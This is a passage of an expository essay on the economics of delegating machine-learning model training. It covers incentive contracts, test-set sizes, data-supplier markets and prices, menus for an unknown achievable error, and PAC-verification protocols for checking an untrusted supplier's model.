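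An agent that chooses between models responds abruptly to a higher share, whereas the hospital's provider responds smoothly to a higher slope. On mathematics problems, Sreenivas and Larson predicted that the agent would switch from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to a three-billion-parameter one when its share reached 37%. If only the larger model existed, the buyer's best share would be about 23% by their formulas. But at 23% the agent would use the smaller model, so the buyer does better to offer 37%.

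The buyer also has to fix the length of the test in advance. Velasevic and colleagues show that paying for each success fails if the buyer can stop at any time. A buyer who leaves after the first success always makes exactly one payment, so the provider picks the model with the lowest cost per success. On a set of software tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but each success cost about 2.8 times as much with Opus, so the provider would choose Sonnet. A prize for a perfect record also fails if the buyer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never wins it and has no reason to use the better model.

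If testing is expensive, the buyer can start with a small test and use the result to decide whether to run a larger one. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts of this kind. It gives an efficient method for finding the best contract when the two tests are independent and the buyer wants the most expensive model. That contract pays for at most one combination of results.

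They also found that a buyer can, in theory, cut the cost of testing to almost nothing by running the larger test at random, extremely rarely, and promising a huge payment for a good result. This works for the same reason as the $11.1 million prize: the agent cares only about the average payment, and nothing limits how large a payment can be. The loophole closes if the buyer cannot commit to a probability of testing, or if the contract caps the payment after the larger test at what she would have paid without it.

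Even a perfectly informative test can cost more than it is worth. In one of their examples, good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, so it would create a surplus of 1. But the only test that can reveal whether he did the work costs her another 1, so she gains nothing from hiring him.

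## When does delegating beat collecting the data oneself?

If the hospital already owned four million labelled records, it could train the 90% model itself and would not need a provider. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues argue informally that delegation is pointless once the test set is large enough to learn from, and they put that limit at D/ε² examples, the upper end of the medium test-set regime.

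That limit leaves out prices. Whether a buyer should delegate depends on what data costs her and what it costs the agent. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't compare her utility from delegating with her utility from collecting the data herself, but the comparison follows from their model in two cases.

### If she cannot get more data

Suppose the principal owns m labelled examples and has no way to collect more. If she trains on all of them, she pays nothing and her utility is 1 − θ − d/m^p. If she delegates and loses nothing to hidden effort, she gets the first-best utility, 1 − θ − (1 + p)e*. Since e* is d/n*^p, delegating is better when

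m < n*·(1 + p)^(−1/p).

The limit is 50% of n* at p = 1 and 44% at p = 1/2, and it falls towards 37% as p approaches zero. For the hospital, it is 1.78 million records. If the hospital trains its own model on that many records, the model is right 87.5% of the time and the hospital has nothing more to pay. The provider's model is right 90% of the time, but the payment reduces the hospital's utility by 0.025, so the two options are equally good.

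Any loss from hidden effort lowers the number of records below which the hospital should delegate. That limit is 640,000 records if the hospital allows for the maximum loss of 0.05 under the guarantee, and about 1.49 million if it allows for the loss of 0.007 that it can expect with 16,200 test patients.

The informal limit of D/ε² is far higher, at four million records for ε = 0.05, and it grows as ε shrinks. But if the hospital owned more than 1.78 million records and kept them to itself, it would never want a provider, however precisely it could test the provider's model.

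The hospital could also share its records with the provider. If it owns 1.78 million, it can keep a few thousand for testing and share the rest, so the provider has to buy only about 2.2 million more. This costs about $139,000 instead of $250,000 and gives the hospital a utility of 0.886, compared with 0.875 from training alone. Ignoring the loss from hidden effort, sharing is better than training alone whenever m is below n*, because up to that point each additional record is worth more than it costs. But the advantage is small when m is close to n*. With three million records, it is worth only about $15,000, and even a slight loss from hidden effort would eliminate it. Privacy rules may also prevent a hospital from sharing patient records.

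### If she can collect more at a price

Now suppose the principal can collect as much data as she likes, but each example costs her r times what it costs the agent. If she works alone, the first-best formulas apply with rα in place of α. She collects n*/r^(1/(p+1)) examples and her utility is

1 − θ − (1 + p)e*·r^(p/(p+1)).

Her gain from delegating is therefore

(1 + p)e*·(r^(p/(p+1)) − 1),

minus the loss from hidden effort and the cost of the test set.

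When r = 1, this expression is zero before the two deductions, so delegating is never better than collecting the data directly. The first-best utility is what the hospital would get by collecting the data itself at the provider's cost, and no contract can improve on it. The table shows the results for hospital costs above the provider's 6.25 cents a record.

| r | Hospital's cost per record | Records it would collect | Accuracy | Utility alone | Gain from first-best delegation |
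|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25 cents | 4 million | 90% | 0.875 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.5 cents | 2.52 million | 88.7% | 0.856 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 25 cents | 1.59 million | 87.1% | 0.831 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 50 cents | 1 million | 85% | 0.800 | 0.075 |
| 27 | $1.69 | 444,000 | 80% | 0.725 | 0.150 |

At r = 8, the hospital working alone would spend $500,000 on a million records and get a model that is right 85% of the time. First-best delegation would raise its utility by 0.075, which is worth $750,000. With a test set of 16,200 patients, hidden effort reduces this gain by at most 0.05. The test set costs $8,100 at 50 cents per patient, or about 0.001 in utility. The hospital is therefore guaranteed a gain of 0.024, or about $240,000, and its expected gain is about 0.067.

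Delegating with this test set is guaranteed to beat collecting the data oneself only if the hospital's costs are at least 4.7 times the provider's. If the loss is really 0.007, a ratio of 1.3 is enough.

Delegating benefits the hospital only because the provider has lower costs or better access to data, and the hospital needs a reasonably large test set to keep that benefit. At r = 8, where the provider collects data at an eighth of the hospital's price, the hospital would get a utility of 0.800 by collecting the data itself. The best linear contract with a single test patient gives it only 0.774. With 16,200 test patients, it gets about 0.867 after paying for the test.

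A hospital that relies on the guarantee would do better with an even larger test. At 50 cents a record, the sum of the guaranteed loss and the cost of testing is smallest at about 160,000 patients. The test then costs $80,000, but the guaranteed loss falls to 0.0175 and the guaranteed gain roughly doubles, to about 0.05. Saig and colleagues found a similar trade-off between the cost of inspection and the agent's profit in their experiments on adaptive contracts. The agent's profit generally fell as the number of possible test results grew, except for a jump where the buyer's best inspection policy changed.

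### When no test set is the right size

The medium test-set regime exists only if n*, the number of records worth training on, is much larger than the test set. The lenient contract needs (8/ε²)·ln(8/ε) test examples to guarantee a loss of at most ε. The number n* can be too small in two ways.

Collecting the data oneself can be better when the model is simple. Suppose the hospital wants a linear rule based on 20 measurements, which has a VC dimension of 21. At 6.25 cents a record, it would order about 512,000 records and get an excess error of 0.0064. The excess error and the data bill, in the same units, total less than 0.01, so a guarantee of losing at most 0.05 is useless. A guarantee of 0.005 requires 2.36 million test patients, more than four times the number of training records. If the hospital has 16,200 labelled patients, it should train on them, which would give an excess error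 of about 0.036 without paying anyone.

The other is expensive data. If each record in the running example cost the provider $4, the first-best order would fall from four million records to 250,000. The hospital could still get a guarantee of 0.05 with 16,200 test patients, but a guarantee of 0.01 would take about 535,000, more than twice the size of the training set.

High prices matter less to a buyer who accepts a larger loss when models are worse anyway. At p = 1/2, n* equals D/e*². If she sets ε equal to e*, the test set is 8·ln(8/e*)/e*², and the training set is larger by a factor of

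D/(8·ln(8/e*)).

Prices then affect the ratio only through the logarithm. The ratio is about 246 for the hospital and would be about 339 if records cost $4. So the gap between testing and training comes mainly from the complexity of the model, and expensive data closes it only for a buyer who insists on a small fixed loss.

### How much data a pilot set can buy

In their experiment where a buyer estimates the learning curve from a small pilot set of labelled images of handwritten digits, Saig and colleagues also measured how much she gains by delegating. For a fixed budget, they divided the size of the training set the agent chose by the size of her pilot set, and called the result the sample-size multiplier.

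The multiplier started at about 10, rose to about 30 at around 190 pilot images, and fell back to about 10 towards 1,000. A buyer with 190 pilot images therefore got a model trained on roughly 5,700 images, and a buyer with 1,000 got one trained on roughly 10,000. The multiplier probably fell because the budget was fixed. Once the buyer's estimate is good enough to use the budget well, having more pilot images doesn't let the buyer afford much more training data.

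Saig and colleagues also fitted a power law, with an exponent of 0.33, to the learning curve of a multilayer perceptron on the same digits. On the fitted curve, accuracy rises from about 67% with 190 images to 89% with 5,700, and from about 81% with 1,000 images to 91% with 10,000.

These gains apply to a buyer who can't collect more data herself. The multiplier compares the agent's training set with her pilot set, not with what she could have bought for the same budget. If she could buy images at the agent's price, she would get more by spending the budget directly, because she has to offer the agent more than the data costs. The experiment shows the value of access to data but gives no reason to delegate when r = 1.

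### Delegating over many rounds

A hospital that buys models repeatedly can also use its payments to teach the provider what it needs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a principal who uses a classifier for T rounds. The agent can collect examples from k sources, such as k different groups of patients. One source matches the principal's task, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round, the agent delivers a classifier and learns from his payment how well it performed.

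The principal's regret is the utility she would get if she had the best classifier in the class for free in every round, minus the utility she actually gets. With linear contracts, her regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/4). Without delegation, she can achieve regret that grows like T^(2/3).

A rough calculation with all constants set to 1 explains the difference. If she works alone and collects N examples, collecting them adds N to her regret, and the excess error of about 1/√N adds about T/√N over all T rounds. Her total regret, N + T/√N, is smallest when N is about T^(2/3), and it is then also about T^(2/3).

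If she delegates, she pays the agent for N rounds, then stops and keeps using a classifier picked at random from those he delivered. Her payments add up to about N. He faces the same kind of trade-off she would face alone, but only over the N rounds in which she pays him, so he collects about N^(2/3) examples. The excess error is about N^(−1/3), and her regret is N + T·N^(−1/3), which is smallest when N is about T^(3/4).

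Over a million rounds, a principal working alone would collect about 10,000 examples. If she delegated, she would pay for about 31,600 rounds and the agent would collect only about 1,000 examples. The agent has no reason to care about the rounds after payments stop, although she uses his classifier in all of them.

The scores he receives don't make up for the missing examples. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner who can ask for the accuracy of any number of classifiers does no better than one who has only the examples. If nothing is known about the task, the learner can't tell which classifiers are worth asking about.

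In their preprint, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues describe the T^(2/3) benchmark as regret "without delegation". In the conference version, they call it regret without information asymmetry, where the agent still collects the data but the principal sees how much and can dictate what the agent does. The rate is the same under both descriptions because an example costs the same whoever collects it.

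If examples cost the principal r times as much as they cost the agent, her regret from collecting the data herself grows to about r^(1/3)·T^(2/3). Delegating with linear contracts is then better when r exceeds about T^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. The required cost advantage grows with T because the agent's incentives become weaker relative to the principal's. This comparison applies to linear contracts, the only kind the paper's lower bound covers. The paper doesn't analyse whether a threshold contract with a medium test set would close the gap.

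Repeated dealings can also help a buyer who doesn't know the agent's costs. Sreenivas and Larson let a learning algorithm try 21 different shares over 3,000 episodes with an agent that chose between two language models for mathematics problems. The algorithm settled on a share close to the theoretical best. However, they had trained the agent beforehand and kept its behaviour fixed, whereas a real supplier might make less effort at first to convince the buyer that a larger share is needed.

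### Where suppliers get their advantage

The market for training data offers some evidence on r, though most of it comes from journalists' interviews. According to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on Chinese and American data companies, AI developers struggle to cover every profession with their own staff. Suppliers find the lawyers, doctors and financial analysts, while the developers keep quality control in-house. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice president of the American supplier Mercor, told the publication that the company makes some datasets for a single client and can deliver others to several. Delivering a dataset to several clients spreads the cost of experts, software and review over several orders.

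Spreading costs this way can produce a large r even if the supplier is no more efficient than the buyer. If eight hospitals with similar patients bought the same four million records, each would cover an eighth of the cost. A hospital that wants exclusive data gives up this saving.

Suppliers keep part of the advantage as profit. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on Mercor's finances. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and it pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and it expects 56% by 2030.

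At a margin of 33%, clients pay about 1.5 times the direct cost. If the hospital's provider added the same mark-up to every record, the gain from first-best delegation at r = 8 would fall from 0.075 to 0.064. At a margin of 56%, it would be 0.051. A buyer gains only if her own costs exceed the supplier's price, so she gains nothing from a supplier with a small cost advantage and a high margin.

Some suppliers seem to have no cost advantage (r = 1). Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes companies that use leading AI models to produce long chains of reasoning, then tidy up the output and sell it as training data. People in the industry told Z Finance that this business can't last, because AI developers can produce the same data themselves.

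AI developers also differ in how much data they buy. One supplier told 硅星人 that Kimi rarely buys any, while ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba increased their purchases in 2026. An industry insider told Z Finance that ByteDance's video team prepares its own data to a higher standard than almost any competitor, because highly paid specialists do the work. The insider said the company's language-model team doesn't do the same because nobody wants to lead the work. Staff who clean data find it hard to show what they contributed, while publishing papers or designing new architectures leads to promotion.

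Effort can also be hidden when the hospital collects its own data. The break-even calculations assume that the hospital knows exactly how much work goes into its records, but its employees can do less than it believes. If they do, the hospital's utility from collecting the data itself is lower than in the table, and delegating becomes worthwhile at a smaller r.

Companies also buy data for reasons other than cost, so growing sales don't prove that suppliers are cheaper. A purchasing manager told Z Finance that some large companies had approved data budgets at the start of the year and wanted to spend them, and that outside suppliers also protect buyers from legal risk when data raises copyright or privacy problems.

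### What data costs and how buyers check it

硅星人 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of how a user behaved in an application. A record of a complete workflow can cost about 10,000 yuan. Wages account for part of these prices. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer who answered an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour and ended up producing training data for Mercor. Each task took several hours. At that rate, a three-hour task would cost $135 in wages, or about $200 with a 50% mark-up.

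At these prices, there may be no medium regime. A model-training team told 硅星人 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples are enough to reach a fairly high standard in some specialised fields. The 16,200 test examples that give the general guarantee of 0.05 would cost 16 to 49 million yuan and could outnumber the training examples. Even the 2,400 test examples that suffice for the hospital would equal almost a quarter of an order of 10,000 examples.

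More detailed grading may reduce the number of test tasks needed. Experts split some tasks into 40 or 50 criteria, and sometimes more than a hundred. A score between 0 and 1 usually varies less than a pass-or-fail result with the same average, and never more, so fewer tasks can give the same precision. The reduction is small if a model tends to meet nearly all of a task's criteria or almost none.

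Many buyers inspect the data instead of testing a model trained on it. Z Finance describes an AI developer in Beijing that budgeted 50 yuan an item for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. The main contractor passed the work on for 30 yuan an item, the next contractor passed it on for 12 to 15, and students did it for 1.5 to 3. Buyers can usually check only 3–5% of the items, so the suppliers prepared the first 5% carefully and filled in the rest with scripts.

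The check was large enough, since 5% of this order is 5,000 items. If 95% of the items are filler, the chance that even ten drawn at random all come from the careful 5% is about one in ten trillion. The trick works only if the supplier can guess which items the buyer will look at. The hospital's test would have the same flaw if the provider had seen the test patients in advance.

Secret checks restore the condition. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies contracts based on questions whose answers the company already knows, in a model where the hidden effort is the quality of each annotation, not the number of examples. Suppliers can also watch the work directly. Mercor required the writer in 凤凰网's article to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed the finished tasks. A supplier may therefore know much about effort that its client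 never sees.

Large buyers have begun to test results as well. In an ablation test, a developer compares a model trained with a supplier's data to one trained without it. The comparison is paired, so the test set can be fairly small. If the two models disagree on 7% of cases, about 2,700 cases are enough to measure the difference to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. But the result also depends on random variation in training and on the rest of the developer's data. Z Finance reports that buyers often judge data by eye or with a very small model, and that one company may find a batch useful while another finds it worthless.

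According to Z Finance, buyers permanently exclude suppliers whose data fails these tests. Losing future orders is a penalty that a one-off contract with limited liability can't impose. If the hospital's provider had a gross margin of 33% on orders that cost him $250,000 to fill, he would earn about $123,000 on each. Stopping at one million records saves him $187,500 once, so losing two future orders would be enough to deter him if the hospital were certain to catch him.

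## What if the buyer does not know how good a model could be?

Even a perfectly precise test does not reveal θ, the lowest achievable error. A model that scores exactly 85% could have been trained on four million records for a hard task (θ = 0.10) or on one million for an easy one (θ = 0.05).

The hospital can't rely on the provider to say whether the task is easy or hard. The first-best order is four million records for $250,000 in both cases, which should produce 90% accuracy on an easy task and 85% on a hard one. The provider would always say the task is hard, because on an easy task he could then reach 85% with a quarter of the records and make a profit of $187,500. The hospital could refuse to pay for anything below 90%, but then he would decline a hard task, because no amount of data reaches 90% on it.

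### A menu of accuracies and payments

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues work out the best contract for a principal who has a list of possible values of θ and a probability for each. They treat the test score as exact and begin with an agent who knows θ. The principal publishes a menu that pairs an accuracy aᵢ with a payment tᵢ for each possible value θᵢ, and the agent chooses one pair.

Let nᵢ be the number of examples it takes to reach aᵢ when the lowest achievable error is θᵢ, and let nᵢⱼ be the number it takes to reach aⱼ in that same case. The menu has to satisfy two kinds of constraint:

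- **Participation:** tᵢ ≥ αnᵢ. The payment covers the cost of the data.
- **Incentive:** tᵢ − αnᵢ ≥ tⱼ − αnᵢⱼ. An agent facing θᵢ earns at least as much from the pair meant for him as from any other.

She chooses the menu that maximizes the average of aᵢ − βtᵢ subject to these constraints. The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it efficiently even for a long list of values.

With two values, we can find most of the solution by hand. Let ν be the probability that the task is easy and Δθ the difference between the two values. Let n be the number of examples the buyer orders on the hard task, and e = d/n^p the excess error that remains with n examples.

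On a hard task she pays the agent exactly αn. On an easy task, he could deliver the same accuracy with an excess error of e + Δθ, which takes fewer examples. Pretending that the task is hard would therefore earn him

R = αn·[1 − (e/(e + Δθ))^(1/p)].

To stop him from pretending, she has to pay him R more than his costs on an easy task. Economists call this extra payment the information rent. It depends on the hard order but not on the easy one, so she still orders the first-best n* examples when the task is easy. She reduces the hard order until

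pd/n^(p+1) = αβ·[1 + (ν/(1 − ν))·(1 − (e/(e + Δθ))^((p+1)/p))].

The left side is the accuracy gained from one more example on the hard task. The right side is the price of that example, raised to reflect the larger rent she would pay if the task turned out to be easy. The published appendix derives the same kind of condition but misprints some of the terms, including the exponent in the rent.

If the hospital thinks both tasks are equally likely, its best menu pays about $167,000 for 83.9% accuracy and $366,000 for 90%. The provider collects 2.67 million records on a hard task, a third fewer than the first-best number. On an easy task he collects the full four million and earns a profit of $116,000. The hospital can publish both pairs as a two-step payment schedule, so it doesn't need to ask him anything. With a finite test set, it would also have to lower both accuracy thresholds and raise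 both payments a little, as with a single threshold.

The next table shows how the result depends on the gap between the two values, again with even odds and an easy task at θ = 0.05.

| Gap Δθ | Records ordered on the hard task | Rent on the easy task | Average loss relative to first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.21 million | $56,000 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 2.67 million | $116,000 | 0.0073 |
| 0.10 | 2.57 million | $137,000 | 0.0086 |
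| 0.20 | 2.53 million | $149,000 | 0.0093 |

The loss levels off because pretending can never save the provider more than the whole cost of the hard order. The hospital's order also depends on how likely it thinks each case is. At a gap of 0.05, if it is 90% sure that the task is easy, it orders only 1.05 million records for the hard case. This lowers the rent to $37,000, but the model will be much worse if the task is hard.

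Sometimes the hospital should not offer a contract for the hard task. If it already has a triage rule that is right 85% of the time, even the first-best contract on a hard task would leave it worse off, with a utility of 0.825. It can then offer only one contract, which pays $250,000 for 90% accuracy. A provider who finds the task hard will decline, and the hospital will keep its rule without paying any rent.

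### When θ could be anything in a range

The problem is harder if θ can be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.10 instead of taking only two values, because the provider can then tell small lies as well as large ones. For example, he can claim that the achievable error is 0.06 when it is 0.05. Near four million records, each percentage point of accuracy costs him $100,000, so this lie saves him roughly that much.

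If the hospital still wanted four million records at every θ, it would have to raise the payment by $100,000 for every percentage point by which the task was easier than the worst case. For example, it would pay $750,000 for 90% accuracy. Its utility would be 0.825 however easy the task was, because the provider would receive the whole benefit of an easier task.

The best menu reduces the order gradually, from four million records at θ = 0.05 to about 1.9 million at θ = 0.10. If all values in this range are equally likely, the average loss relative to the first-best is about 0.015, or $150,000. That is twice the loss when θ can take only the two values at the ends of the range.

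### A provider who learns θ while he works

A real provider probably doesn't know θ when he signs the contract. He finds out as he collects data, and what he does next depends on how he learns, which the principal can't predict. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore consider two simple contracts whose effects she can predict.

A pooling contract offers one payment for one accuracy. The hospital might pay $250,000 for 85%. The provider collects a million records and tests his model. If it is right 85% of the time, he stops. Otherwise the task is hard, and he buys three million more, because the payment still covers his total cost. The principal gets the same accuracy for the same money in both cases, so the best pooling contract is the first-best contract for the hard task. Compared with the first-best, she loses ν·Δθ on average, which is 0.025 for the hospital.

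A separating contract is a menu of two data orders, both large enough for the agent to work out θ before he has to choose between them. The researchers assume that this takes at least k/(Δθ)² examples, where k is smaller for an agent who learns faster. When the values of θ are close together, this minimum becomes very large and the principal has to order more data than she wants.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated both contracts at p = 1/2, with gaps from 0 to 0.5, and gave the principal whichever was better. Pooling was better below some gap and separating was better above it. For small and large gaps, the principal's utility was close to what she would get with an agent who knew θ from the start. The shortfall was largest at intermediate gaps, and this maximum grew with k.

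The size of k depends on what the provider knows about the error curve. If he knows the curve exactly, he can train a model on a million records and check whether it is right 85% or 80% of the time. A few hundred held-out records are enough for that, so k is small and the minimum order hardly matters. If he doesn't know the curve, a poor score could mean a hard task or too little data. He may then have to learn a nearly optimal model before he can tell which, and that would make k about as large as the VC dimension D.

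With k = 10,000 and a gap of 0.05, the hospital has to order four million records for both tasks, and its loss rises from 0.0073 to 0.0094. At a gap of 0.04, the minimum order is 6.25 million records and the loss is about 0.019, nearly as much as with pooling and almost three times the loss with a provider who knows θ. For smaller gaps, the hospital should use the pooling contract.

### Certifying that no model does much better

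The hospital could avoid these losses if it could find out θ for itself. If θ has two equally likely values 0.05 apart, knowing which is correct would be worth up to $73,000, enough for about 145,000 labelled patients at 50 cents each.

But it is much easier to check that a model has an error of 0.15 than that no model in the class has an error below 0.10. A test on 738 patients is enough to check one model's error to within five percentage points, whereas the claim about the class covers every model in it, including those that nobody has trained.

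Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff proposed in 2021 that the supplier could help prove the second claim. In their setting, called PAC verification, an untrusted supplier exchanges messages with a buyer who has a small sample of her own. If the supplier is honest, she should get an ε-optimal model with high probability. If he is dishonest, she should either reject his model or still get an ε-optimal one, whatever he tries. If the hospital accepts a model with an error of 0.15 under such a protocol with ε = 0.05, it knows that θ is at least 0.10, so the task really was hard.

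Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, suggest that this could support a business that collects data, trains a model and proves its quality to buyers. They also prove that, for every class of VC dimension D, the buyer needs at least on the order of √D/ε² examples of her own, even if the supplier knows the whole distribution and has unlimited computing power.

The 10,000 types of patient from the lower bound for learning also illustrate where √D comes from. Suppose either that all the labels are coin flips, or that each type has a better decision that is right 60% of the time. The best model is right 50% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. The hospital doesn't know which decision is better for which type, so it can't distinguish the two cases using only one patient of each type. It needs pairs of patients of the same type, whose labels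 agree 50% of the time in the first case and 52% in the second. Among 12,000 patients there are about 7,200 such pairs. The expected number of agreements differs by 144 between the two cases, while the standard deviation is about 42. The number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of patients divided by the number of types, D, so the number of patients needed grows only as √D.

With constants set to 1, certifying that the hospital's model is nearly optimal at ε = 0.05 takes √D/ε² = 40,000 examples, compared with four million for learning. If the model becomes more complex and D rises to a million, certification takes 400,000 examples. The 16,200 test patients that limit the loss from hidden effort to 0.05 would still be enough, because that number does not depend on the model's complexity.

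For some classes, verification saves the buyer almost no data. Mutreja and Shafer report that Goldwasser and colleagues found classes for which the buyer needs nearly D examples if the verified model has to belong to the class.

Verification does save data for unions of intervals, such as a rule that admits a patient when one blood measurement falls into any of j ranges. Learning such a rule takes about j/ε² examples. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, the supplier divides the measurement's range into about j/ε pieces that are equally common among patients. He reports how often each label occurs in each piece, and the buyer uses her own sample to test whether his report is accurate. Testing a reported distribution over N possible outcomes takes about √N/ε² examples, so with j/ε pieces she needs about √j/ε^2.5. She can then find the best rule from his report without more data. The earlier protocol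 of Goldwasser and colleagues covered only a restricted version of this class and allowed up to twice the lowest achievable error, plus ε.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduced the number of examples needed for intervals to √j/ε², which matches the lower bound. The buyer checks the supplier's report only for differences that would change the measured error of some rule in the class. For 5,000 intervals at ε = 0.05, with constants set to 1, she needs about 28,000 examples instead of 126,000.

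The results also cover rules based on several measurements, where the model admits patients who fall into any of j separate rectangles. For a fixed number of measurements q, the buyer needs about j^(6/7)·log^q(j) examples, multiplied by a large power of 1/ε. This is fewer than learning takes only when j is enormous. With two measurements and 10,000 rectangles, the factor that depends on j is already about 228,000.

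Bun and colleagues also show how the limit depends on the population. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random labels on m examples from a given distribution. If this complexity exceeds 4ε at some sufficiently large m, the buyer needs at least on the order of √m examples. This holds even if an honest supplier only has to succeed when the patients follow the distribution she expects.

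None of these protocols covers the neural network a hospital would probably buy. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) extends the approach to more classes of Boolean functions, partly by giving the supplier more powerful access to the data than the buyer has. The supplier may also object to handing over a description of his data. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out that this research treats him as an adversary and doesn't consider how to pay him for improving the model.

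### Easier things to certify

A buyer may not need to know the best possible error. Mutreja and Shafer also define verification relative to an algorithm, where the model only has to be about as good as the models the agreed algorithm would produce on average. For the hospital, the standard could be a particular training method run on four million records. Such a certificate would deal with both hidden effort and the unknown θ, because a provider who used one million records would fall short of the standard whether the task was easy or hard.

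Their protocol applies to algorithms that use the data only through statistical queries, which are requests for averages such as the share of patients over 60 whom doctors admitted. The protocol saves data if the queries divide the population into few enough groups. For the same kind of algorithm, Michael Ngo and Michael Kim's *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) describes certificates that anyone with suitable data can check, without any back-and-forth with the supplier.

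The hospital could also hire two competing providers and ask only which of their models is better. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a buyer who compares two models with the help of two competing provers. If she has only labelled examples, she may need at least on the order of 1/η of them, where η is the error she tolerates, because she can't refute a claim that the worse model is perfect until she sees a case it gets wrong. This minimum doesn't grow with the complexity of the models. However, the comparison doesn't reveal θ, so two providers who both collected too little data could still deliver equally mediocre models.

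### Can the hospital measure θ without help?

If the hospital trusted its error curve completely, it could train a pilot model and subtract the known excess error. With 100,000 records, the excess error would be 0.316, and the pilot model would be right 63.4% of the time on an easy task and 58.4% on a hard one. But if the constant d were 10% larger than the hospital believed, accuracy would be 3.2 percentage points lower. The hospital would wrongly attribute this drop to θ, and the drop is more than half the 5-point difference the hospital is trying to detect.

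Without a trusted curve, checking whether a class fits the data can take almost as many examples as learning. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020), in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing*, consider a buyer who gets random labelled examples from an unknown population. She only wants to know whether some model in the class is perfect or every model has an error of at least a fixed ε. For linear classifiers with q features, telling these two cases apart takes at least on the order of q/log q examples, while learning takes on the order of q. For unions of j intervals, telling them apart takes at least on the order of j/log j examples.

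The proof uses labels that are random but fixed for each type of patient. A flexible model class can fit such labels perfectly if there are few types, but not if there are many. So to decide whether the class fits, the buyer has to find out whether the population has few types or many, which is known to take nearly as much data as seeing most of the types.

One exception is the class of all rules that admit every patient with a positive result on a certain blood test and may do anything with the others. Learning such a rule can take an enormous number of examples, because the class allows every possible combination of admission decisions for the patients who test negative. Checking whether the class fits takes only about 1/ε examples, since the buyer only needs to look for patients who tested positive but should not have been admitted.

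Blais and colleagues also note that about √j examples are enough for unions of j intervals if the buyer knows how the measurement is distributed among patients. Hospitals often have plenty of unlabelled records for estimating this distribution.

Unlabelled records help even more if the hospital can choose which ones to label. Blum and Hu (2017), in *Active Tolerant Testing*, estimate the error of the best union of j intervals to within ε from about (1/ε⁶)·log(1/ε) labels, however large j is. Their method also needs about (j/ε²)·log(1/ε) unlabelled records. At ε = 0.05 and with constants set to 1, it needs about 190 million labels, which is fewer than learning needs only when there are more than about 480,000 intervals.

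Another of their methods is more practical. Nearest-neighbour classification gives each new patient the label of the most similar patient on record. To predict how well it would do if all the records had labels, the hospital picks a random new patient, finds the most similar record, labels both and checks whether they agree. On the order of 1/ε² pairs are enough, or 738 at ε = 0.05 with 95% confidence. If nearest-neighbour classification would be right 88% of the time, a provider can't credibly claim that 85% is the best anyone could do. But a poor result wouldn't show that the task is hard, since another method might do much better.

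For linear models, the hospital can estimate how well the best model could fit with less data than it needs to find that model. Kong and Valiant (2018) show how to estimate the share of the variation in an outcome that the best linear function of q features can explain, in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*. This takes on the order of √q examples if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, or if the hospital knows their correlations and can correct for them. Finding the function itself takes on the order of q examples. The outcome doesn't have to be a linear function plus noise, but the data must not contain too many extreme values.

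The estimate can be computed as an average over pairs of patients. Each pair contributes the product of the two patients' outcomes, multiplied by the inner product of their feature lists. When the features and outcomes are standardised, this average estimates the share of variance that the best linear function explains. The value from a single pair has a standard deviation of around √q, but s patients provide about s²/2 pairs, which reduces the noise in the average to roughly √q/s. With 10,000 features and constants set to 1, an error of 0.05 takes about 2,200 patients.

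The saving shrinks when the buyer doesn't know the correlations. If no combination of features has a variance close to zero, the number of examples needed grows as q^(1 − 1/log(1/ε)). Without that condition, it grows as q^(1 − √ε) if the feature variances and the coefficients are bounded. Kong and Valiant prove that both rates are the best possible. They also prove that if nothing limits the variances or the coefficients, no method works with far fewer than q examples.

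The results for classification need stronger assumptions. The features must follow a normal distribution, the labels must follow a logistic model, and both labels must be equally common. A hospital that sends most of its patients home doesn't meet the last condition. Even where the method applies, it gives only the error of the best linear classifier, and a provider with a neural network might do better.

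The table compares what a buyer can find out and how many labelled examples it takes, leaving out constants and the required confidence.

| What she wants to know | Conditions | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| The error of one delivered model | None beyond a private random sample | 1/ε² |
| Whether a model is ε-optimal, any class | A supplier tries to prove it | At least √D/ε² |
| Whether a union of j intervals is ε-optimal | A supplier tries to prove it | √j/ε² |
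| Whether some linear classifier with q features is perfect | She works alone, the population is unknown and ε is fixed | At least q/log q |
| The error of the best union of j intervals | She chooses which records to label | (1/ε⁶)·log(1/ε) |
| The variance explained by the best linear function of q features | She knows the correlations and ε is fixed | √q |
| An ε-optimal model | She learns it herself | D/ε² |

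Kong and Valiant suggest that data sellers could use their method to let clients "verify then buy". The seller would give away a sample too small to train on but large enough to show how useful the full dataset would be. The hospital could ask the provider for such a sample before choosing a contract, but it would have to check that the sample's patients resemble its own.

### When the error curve is unknown too

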